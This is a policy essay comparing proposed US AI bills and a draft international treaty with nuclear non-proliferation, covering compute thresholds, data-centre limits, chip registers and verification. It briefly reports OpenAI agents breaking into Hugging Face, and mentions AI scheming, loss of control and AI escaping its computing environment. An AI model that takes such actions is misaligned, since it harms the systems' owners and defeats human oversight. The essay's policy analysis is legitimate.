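|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $21 million | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $210 million | 9.5 months |

Each extra dollar of rent per chip-hour adds about $7 million to the cost of the smaller run and $70 million to the larger. These estimates are probably a little low, since the same method gives about 26 million chip-hours for Meta's larger model, and Meta reported about 31 million. The estimates also leave out salaries, data, failed runs and preliminary experiments. But newer chips perform more operations per dollar, so the cost of reaching a fixed computing threshold falls over time.

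Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, and had counted about two new ones a month during 2024. If that pace held, there would now be more than 60. Epoch projected in 2025 that about ten models would pass 10^26 by 2026.

None of the developers known to have crossed 10^25 appears to be small. They are mostly technology giants such as Google and Meta, along with start-ups that have raised enormous sums. Even the French company Mistral, one of the less wealthy among them, had raised more than a billion euros. A university group or a start-up with ten employees is very unlikely to spend $21 million on one training run. But $21 million is within reach of a well-funded start-up, so the lower threshold could eventually affect companies far smaller than OpenAI. The higher one is much less likely to do so soon. (Some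 state laws add a revenue test, and some draft treaties would set the computing limit lower than either bill.)

### Better models with less computing

A limit on training compute becomes a weaker limit on ability as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers at Epoch estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about 27 months. Soon after, a developer could build its equal without exceeding a limit of 10^25 operations.

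The rate may now be higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Its measure covers more than algorithms, so it doesn't translate directly into a halving time. But if algorithmic progress alone had doubled in speed, the tenfold fall would take about 13 months.

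The pause might even encourage this kind of research. A company with enough chips for one run of 10^25 operations a month could instead run a hundred experiments of 10^23 operations each, and could have its existing models help design them. It might then emerge from a two-year pause with much better methods and many available chips, and make the postponed progress all at once. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that software improvements already drive fast progress, and that AI systems which speed up AI research could start a runaway feedback loop. A limit on large runs would not directly stop such a loop.

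Eth and Davidson also consider a reason to doubt this outcome. Finding better algorithms might itself take rapidly growing amounts of computing, because some methods work well in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. If that is generally true, a limit on large runs would also slow the search for better algorithms, and a pause would gain more time than the eight-month figure implies, though still a limited amount.

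A second way to improve results is to use more computing when running the model. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens, or half a second's work for the chip in the table. Writing a million tokens of reasoning before answering would take the chip about eight minutes. Reasoning models often solve much harder problems this way, and none of that computing counts as training. Training a model to reason well does count, but customers can then get better answers from the same model by paying for more computing.

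Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, takes even less computation. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, produced largely with its reasoning model, R1. The version with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on several mathematics and programming tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

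But distillation mostly helps weaker developers catch up. A student model rarely surpasses its teacher in every area, so if nobody could train a stronger teacher, distillation would spread existing abilities more widely without raising the maximum by much. This offers some reassurance to people worried mainly about superintelligence, but very little to those worried about hacking, because today's models can already hack and distillation would make that ability cheap to obtain.

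### The case for a threshold anyway

The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute works best as a first filter. It is easy to estimate in advance, hard to hide at large scale and irrelevant to nearly all small developers. A regulator can use it to pick out models for closer review, then test each one to decide what to do about it. The European Union's AI Act uses the same 10^25 figure in this way. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses systemic risk, so its developer must evaluate it and report serious incidents. The developer may contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

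This defence suits the Sanders-Casar charters better than the pause. Once charters were available, the threshold would determine who had to apply, and the department could examine each applicant. During the pause, a developer above the threshold would have to stop even if its model was harmless, and one just below it could continue even with a harmful one.

The pause has a different justification, which is that a crude limit on computing may be the only rule that could work immediately. On the day the bill became law, the department would have no testers, no published tests and possibly no secretary, but a prosecutor could still use a company's records and electricity bills to establish how many chips it had used and for how long. The limit would therefore be worth replacing once the department can test models, or at least lowering as algorithms improve, because a fixed limit would become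 weaker every year the pause continued.

### A higher line and a daily fine

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, took a milder approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation, their bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model would fall below this threshold by a factor of about 2.6. The Secretary of Energy could write a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it. Requiring approval guards against a secretary who wants to regulate everything, but it would also slow updates in a field where what a given amount of computing can achieve changes within months.

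The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate would not stop anyone from training a model, but it would forbid anyone who has not complied with its testing programme from deploying one. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, and developers would have to supply information about a system's training and design on request. The programme would look for risks including loss of control, scheming, threats to critical infrastructure and an adversary turning a system into a weapon.

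A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so it might accept the minimum fine of $1 million a day to release a valuable model early. At the rental price used above, the fines would take about seven months to equal the cost of one 10^26 run. But the fine could exceed the minimum, and a defiant company would also have to explain itself to investors and customers. A start-up could not survive even the minimum fine for long, though very few start-ups can currently afford to build a model that would incur it.

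A broader bill by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes a programme with the same name and much the same purpose, according to a section-by-section summary from her office. Compulsory testing therefore has Republican sponsors, which a pause on training so far lacks. The main weakness of compulsory testing, which the Hugging Face incident exposed, is that the ban on deployment would not apply to a company that kept a model for its own use. The government would have to know enough about such a model to request information on it.

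### Stopping the data centres instead

Sanders's earlier bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026, would restrict data centers rather than models. Developers could keep training models of any size on the chips they already had, but they could not add more. Sanders's office nonetheless called the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

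Under the U.S. Senate text, a site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the text does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or equipment to supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Adjacent sites under common ownership count as one, so a company could not avoid the 20-megawatt threshold by putting two 15-megawatt halls next to each other.

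A data centre needs about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 chip, including cooling and other equipment. A 20-megawatt site could therefore run about 14,000 of them, enough to perform 10^25 operations in three weeks. So the size limit roughly matches the Sanders-Casar threshold, at least for the H100. But the 20-megawatt test also applies to computing unrelated to AI. A large liquid-cooled supercomputer that only forecast the weather would count, and its owner could not upgrade it. A smaller site might also count if a court decided that it ran AI "at scale".

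*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) mentions only the construction of new centres in a heading, but the bill also forbids upgrades to existing ones and applies to work already under way. The text does not settle whether replacing worn-out chips with faster ones counts as an upgrade, which would have large financial consequences for the industry. Because the restriction covers sites that operate models as well as those that train them, it would also limit the growth of run-time computing, which the 10^25 threshold does not count.

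The conditions for lifting the moratorium are much harder to meet than those for ending the Sanders-Casar pause. Congress would have to pass one or more laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release and ensuring that the economic gains benefit workers, with policies to prevent job losses and share the companies' wealth. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium.

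An AI safety law alone would therefore not end the construction halt. If Congress passed both of Sanders's bills, the new department's approval process would probably satisfy the first condition, but the halt would continue after the training pause ended. The conditions would not legally bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting them. In practice, they would give the moratorium's supporters a long list of demands to bargain over.

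The bill sets no fines or prison terms, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also report every quarter on each data centre's energy, water, emissions, noise and jobs. Construction is easier to police than training because a half-built data centre is visible from the road, while an inspector cannot tell by looking at a finished one what its chips are computing.

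The bill's findings quote the heads of two frontier developers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The bill uses export controls to put pressure on other countries. From the day it became law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to block exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. Since no country is likely to have such laws in full, the result would be close to a worldwide embargo on American AI chips. This would slow AI development in countries that depend on American suppliers, but would also give them a strong reason to make their own chips or buy them elsewhere.

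## How nuclear non-proliferation works and what the AI proposals take from it

Nuclear non-proliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. Its tools include a treaty, inspections, export controls and national criminal laws. The AI proposals use several of the same tools, including export controls.

Nuclear non-proliferation depends on the fact that the hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the material. Mined uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to raise that share to 3–5% for most power stations and about 90% for a typical weapon. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside working reactors and can be chemically separated from the used fuel. Because both materials can also fuel power stations, most countries may have them but must account for them.

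### The treaty's bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. It has 191 members, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China are "nuclear-weapon states", meaning that they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

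The five nuclear-weapon states promise in Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. The other members promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article III also forbids any member to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply.

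In return, Article IV gives members a right to peaceful nuclear energy and to one another's help in developing it. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

The treaty thus imposes unequal obligations. More than 180 countries must renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while five others may keep their weapons and choose which facilities to open to inspectors. Those five still have nearly 12,000 warheads between them, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. India, which has long called the arrangement discriminatory, never joined, and neither did Pakistan or Israel.

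Most countries accepted the deal anyway, partly because a country without the bomb is safer if its neighbours don't have it either. Argentina and Brazil had worked on enrichment in secret. In 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's plants, and both joined the treaty later that decade.

### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or more). For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4%. Inspectors have traditionally aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and within a year for low-enriched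 uranium, which takes longer to turn into a weapon.

The basic calculation is the one a shopkeeper uses to find out whether stock has gone missing:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480. It should have 120 left. If inspectors measure 119, the missing kilogram may have been stolen, but it may also be stuck in the pipes or be a measurement error. Measurement errors grow with the size of the plant. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year with 1% uncertainty could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

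Inspectors try to make sure that nobody moves nuclear material or equipment unseen. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities. It uses over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and containers, according to agency figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

Nuclear material accounts and cameras are little use at a site nobody has declared. Iraq pursued a secret enrichment programme while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned the extent of it only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that adopt it. The agency has also relied on other governments' intelligence, including about North Korea and Iran.

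If the IAEA cannot verify that a country has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use, the agency's board can report that country to the United Nations Security Council. The board does not have to prove that the country is building a bomb. But the five nuclear-weapon states are the Council's permanent members, and each can veto sanctions.

### Controlling exports

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. Its members keep a list of specialised nuclear goods, such as reactors and centrifuges. Since 1992 they have generally agreed to sell these goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material. A second list covers goods that also have other industrial uses, such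 as very strong steel that can be used in centrifuges.

The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own export licences. In 2008 the United States persuaded the members to make an exception for India, even though India still refused to join the treaty or put all its facilities under safeguards.

### Whether 20 years matches the nuclear penalties

The treaty binds governments, which then need domestic laws to bind people and companies. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office likened the bill's 20-year maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but American law has several such penalties, and only one has a 20-year maximum.

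| Conduct | Provisions | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making or possessing a nuclear weapon | 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) | 25 years to life |
| Handling plutonium or enriched uranium, or running a nuclear plant, without the required licence | 42 U.S.C. 2077, 2131 and 2272(a) | up to 10 years, or up to life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation |
| Helping a terrorist group or state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme | 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | up to 20 years |
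| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon (a "dirty bomb") | 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | any term up to life |

The sponsors' maximum sentence for building a superintelligence matches the penalty for helping a terrorist group or a hostile state with its weapons programme. The offence they name for comparison, developing a nuclear weapon, carries a minimum of 25 years, which is longer than their maximum. Their maximum is surprisingly lenient if they believe that superintelligence could kill everyone.

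The bill looks harsher than nuclear law when the offence is closer to breaking a licensing rule. Under the September summary, the 20-year maximum applied to violations of both the pause and the ban. A large training run during the pause resembles enriching uranium without a licence, which normally carries at most ten years. The bill also punishes recklessness, whereas a prosecutor in a nuclear weapons case must show that the defendant acted knowingly. The "corporate death penalty" would dissolve a company, which none of these nuclear provisions does.

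### Chips for uranium, training runs for enrichment

In the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, superintelligence corresponds to the bomb, and advanced AI after the pause corresponds more closely to enriched uranium. Companies in several countries legally enrich uranium and sell it to power stations, and after the pause companies could build and sell advanced AI under a charter. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* instead described the bill as making superintelligence "as legally taboo as enriched uranium".

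Most of the other counterparts come from the draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. They modelled the draft's preamble on that of the nuclear treaty.

| Nuclear system | AI counterpart | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | AI chips | MIRI draft |
| Enrichment | Training runs | MIRI draft; Sanders-Casar pause |
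| Accounts of nuclear material | Registers of chips | MIRI draft |
| IAEA inspectors | Inspectors at data centres | MIRI draft |
| Nuclear export controls | Chip export controls | Both, and existing American law |
| Prison for building a bomb | Prison for building superintelligence | Sanders-Casar bill |
| Right to peaceful nuclear energy | Continued use of existing and specialised AI | MIRI draft |

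Chips resemble nuclear material in being scarce physical objects that inspectors can count, while training, like enrichment, is the slow and expensive process that turns an ordinary input into something potentially dangerous. (Whether the resemblance goes deep enough to support the same kind of law is a separate question.)

Uranium enrichment and AI training are also similar in that most of the work usually comes early. Enriching uranium to 4%, for reactor fuel, takes about three quarters of the effort needed to reach weapons-grade 90%, because it removes most of the unwanted material. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, so inspectors have to track the fuel too. AI developers have likewise usually spent most of their training compute on a model's initial training, so a limit on new models achieves less if people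 can improve old ones with little compute.

Governments have gone further with export controls than with any of the other tools. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it later loosened the rules for some chips. A bipartisan U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions*, would make the Commerce Department require licences to export certain chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. That last provision resembles nuclear practice, in which a supplier usually wants a say in where its goods go after the first sale.

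### The limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would stop the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while leaving most current AI in use. The United States and China would lead it, and the aim is for every country to join. For training, the draft sets these limits:

| Training operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
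| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 in further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The draft's upper limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, which the American pause would have allowed, took more than three times that limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Owners could keep running those models. At a rent of $3 per chip-hour, a training run at the limit costs about $2 million, so the draft would affect some companies too small for the American bill to cover.

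A developer planning a run in the monitored range would have to give the agreement's technical body its code and access to all its training data. One American and one Chinese inspector, both on site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list, and the technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also grant exemptions, even for runs above 10^24, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

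### Registering the chips

A limit on training is only useful if inspectors can find the chips. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of waste that still contains plutonium.

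Private owners could keep their chips. Big data centres would mostly stay where they are, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely.

The figure of 16 is meant to make cheating slow. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the largest unregistered cluster manages:

16 × (4 × 10^14) = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

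Scher and colleagues estimate only two years. They assume the developer uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit numbers, and keeps the chips at 50% of their maximum speed rather than about 40%. Two years is the safer figure for planning, since a cheat would presumably use the fastest method available. Newer chips would not help a cheat much, because the draft counts chips by their computing power, so one twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

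The cluster limit gives much weaker protection against further training of existing models. The same 16 chips could reach the cap on such training, 10^23 operations, in about six months by the slower calculation and about ten weeks by the faster one. The authors accept that nobody can stop people using powerful open-weight models they have already downloaded, but think it feasible to prevent large modifications. That looks optimistic by their own arithmetic, because anyone with such a model and half a million dollars could break the rule in a back room within months.

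### Restricting research

Better algorithms would gradually make all of these limits ineffective, along with the Sanders-Casar threshold. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, in a little over four years a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22, which 16 chips could perform in one to three weeks.

The draft therefore restricts research into making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips and into training a model across many scattered sites, which could let people avoid the cluster limit. The technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or modelling the climate,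 could continue as long as it did not advance AI's general abilities.

Inspectors would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to track a significant share of them.

The closest nuclear precedent is American secrecy law. Since 1946, information about designing nuclear weapons has been legally secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech rights. An AI research ban would be harder to defend,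 because much of the relevant knowledge is already in public papers and the researchers work all over the world.

### Inspections, force and withdrawal

The draft provides for continuous monitoring of declared data centres through measures such as resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power-use readings. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check whether it matched the owner's description. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

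Suspected secret sites would be subject to "challenge inspections". A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. Even under that easier rule, no country has ever requested one. To make up for the weakness of inspections, Scher and colleagues rely heavily on American and Chinese spies and on whistleblowers, who could claim asylum abroad.

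The draft is much more explicit about force than the nuclear treaty. If sanctions failed, a member could sabotage computers or bomb data centres to stop someone developing superintelligence, including in a country that had never joined. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Countries have used force against nuclear programmes, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, but the nuclear treaty does not authorise it.

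Leaving would also be harder under the MIRI draft. A country can withdraw from the nuclear treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea tested a bomb less than four years after announcing its withdrawal. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

On paper the draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty, because the training limits are the same for everyone and the United States would be giving up its lead. But the two founding members could veto the technical body's decisions and would inspect everyone else. Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips, which is a stronger inducement to join than anything in the nuclear treaty, but governments with no say on the council may feel they had little choice.

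### *A Narrow Path* and the bill's foreign policy

ControlAI, which drafted the Sobel bill, set out a broader plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The plan aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would first require licences for large training runs in their own countries and prohibit the most dangerous kinds of system, including AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its computing environment. They would then agree a treaty, with an international commission to oversee it and a joint laboratory to develop advanced AI safely.

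The joint laboratory is closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946 than to the nuclear treaty. In that plan, the United States proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working.

The Sanders-Casar bill leaves the design of any treaty to diplomats. According to the September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world" through agreements, cooperation with allies and measures such as export controls. Roll Call reports that the bill as introduced would require the new AI department to work with the State Department to pursue international agreements on a ban. The department could meet this duty without reaching an agreement. The president controls negotiations,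 and a formal treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

President Trump has given little sign of wanting such a treaty. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, the week China's president, Xi Jinping, came to Washington. Sanders urged the two leaders to agree on limits, including a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". That would be a more realistic start. MIRI also suggests building up to its full agreement in stages.

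Without an agreement, an American pause might not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

Nuclear history offers some support for stopping before there is a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed, but in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

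## Whether the nuclear comparison holds

In September 2026 Sanders urged President Trump to negotiate an AI treaty with Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev on nuclear weapons, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). Under the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, their countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles they already owned. The non-proliferation treaty lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons and bars the others from getting them. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop every country, including the two strongest, from building something nobody has yet.

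The case for copying the nuclear system rests on five premises:

1. Superintelligence would be about as dangerous as nuclear weapons.
2. Building it takes a scarce input that governments can trace.
3. Inspectors could detect a violation in time to stop it.
4. The great powers would all gain from restraint.
5. Nuclear non-proliferation has worked.

A weakness in one premise makes the others matter more. If governments could not trace chips, for instance, inspectors would depend almost entirely on what each country chose to show them.

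### How dangerous, and how anyone would know

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sanders has also used a smaller comparison, telling reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months and may eventually kill about 4,000, by one United Nations-backed estimate, while Covid-19 killed millions. Most countries with nuclear power kept their reactors after Chernobyl and tightened safety rules. A danger on the scale of Chernobyl supports charters and inspections better than it supports a ban.

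The evidence is also weaker than it was for the bomb. When governments signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968, nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, which makes the danger easy to dismiss. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump likened the warnings to those about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). (Scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are causing climate change, so the comparison is less damning than Trump meant it to be.)

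Nuclear history offers a discouraging precedent for trying to act before there is proof. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold measurements that could help show whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published theirs anyway, and Germany began its uranium research soon afterwards.

Superintelligence also differs from nuclear weapons in whom it would endanger. A bomb gives its owner power over other people, but the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill fear a system that nobody could control, including the country that built it. A government that shared this fear would have reason to obey a ban for its own safety, and that reason doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. A government that expected to keep control would instead see superintelligence as an extremely valuable weapon. The success of a ban would therefore depend as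 much on whether governments thought they could control superintelligence as on how dangerous it really was.

### Chips, uranium and copied files

The best AI chips are easier to control at the factory than nuclear material is, because very few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the chips' finest features, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. By contrast, more than a dozen countries mine uranium, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

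Once sold, AI chips are much harder to control than plutonium. Nvidia says it sold about four million chips of the H100's generation alone. The buyers include banks, hospitals and universities with no interest in superintelligence, whereas hardly any ordinary business has a use for plutonium. Smugglers already get round American limits on chip exports to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated that they moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they could perform 10^25 operations in about two days.

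A country can also use chips it doesn't own by renting computing power over the internet, but it can't enrich uranium that way. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

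The comparison is weakest for a finished model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it anywhere in under three minutes, and three H100 chips have enough memory to run it. The kind of accounting used to detect missing plutonium would not detect a copied model, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

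Controlling chips is therefore a good way to restrict large training runs but not finished models, so the controls would have to work before a dangerous model existed. They would also work only if building superintelligence required very large runs. If a small group could build it with better algorithms and a few hundred chips, governments would have no equivalent of enriched uranium to monitor.

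### What inspectors could check

The IAEA checks that a country's declaration is both correct and complete, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes. For AI, this means checking that the declared chips are doing what their owner says and that there are no undeclared chips.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit described a plausible method for checking whether a developer has described a training run truthfully. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training, along with the data and code used in between. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each on trusted chips, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer has lied about 50 of them. An inspector who repeats 60 has about a 5% chance of missing every false one (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046), and repeating them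 takes 6% of the original computing.

Small rounding differences between chips complicate this, since an honest rerun may not match exactly. The inspector must also see the data and code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof might eventually avoid this disclosure, because it shows mathematically that someone performed a calculation as described while keeping its private contents hidden. But existing versions for AI reveal the model's architecture, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

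The same report describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. It concludes that together these could eventually let governments verify compliance, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise finds that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible. Its near-term outlook is more hopeful, because physical access can often take their place. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and look at the cables can rely on much simpler hardware.

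The methods ready now are therefore mostly old-fashioned: site visits, satellite images, electricity records and informants. Nvidia also said in December 2025 that it had built optional software to show roughly where its chips are. This could help find smuggled chips, but a smuggler could choose not to install it.

Hidden sites are the bigger problem. A cheat with 1,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in nearly ten months, using 1.4 megawatts, about as much as a mid-sized hospital, and satellites will not find a site like that. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, since centrifuge plants are compact and use little power. Iran began building one inside a mountain near Qom, and Western governments exposed it in 2009, before it began operating. The IAEA learned about a suspected Syrian reactor only after Israel had bombed it.

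Inspectors would have to detect violations faster for AI than for nuclear material. The IAEA aims to detect diverted plutonium within a month, but 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in three days, so the largest sites would need the continuous monitoring that the MIRI draft proposes. None of these checks would show whether a permitted system is behaving safely. An inspector counting chips at OpenAI in July would not have detected that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

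Mauricio Baker, who studied the nuclear precedents in 2023, concluded that enough preparation could make AI rules no harder to verify than the nuclear arms agreements that had been verified successfully. That seems right for giant training runs in declared data centres, but it does not apply to a limit as low as 10^25 operations. A determined government could already hide a training run of that size, and hiding one will get easier as chips improve.

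### What Washington and Beijing want

The nuclear treaty's unequal terms suit the United States and China. At their Washington summit in September, both governments said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). A superintelligence ban would require both to give up something they may want for themselves, and the nuclear treaty offers little guidance on that.

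Trump rejected international oversight of AI at the UN General Assembly and said the United States was far ahead of China. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were on their way to the UN at the time to ask for that oversight (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). China has been more enthusiastic about international AI institutions. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, likely to be based in Shanghai, but the proposal did not include a halt to building advanced AI.

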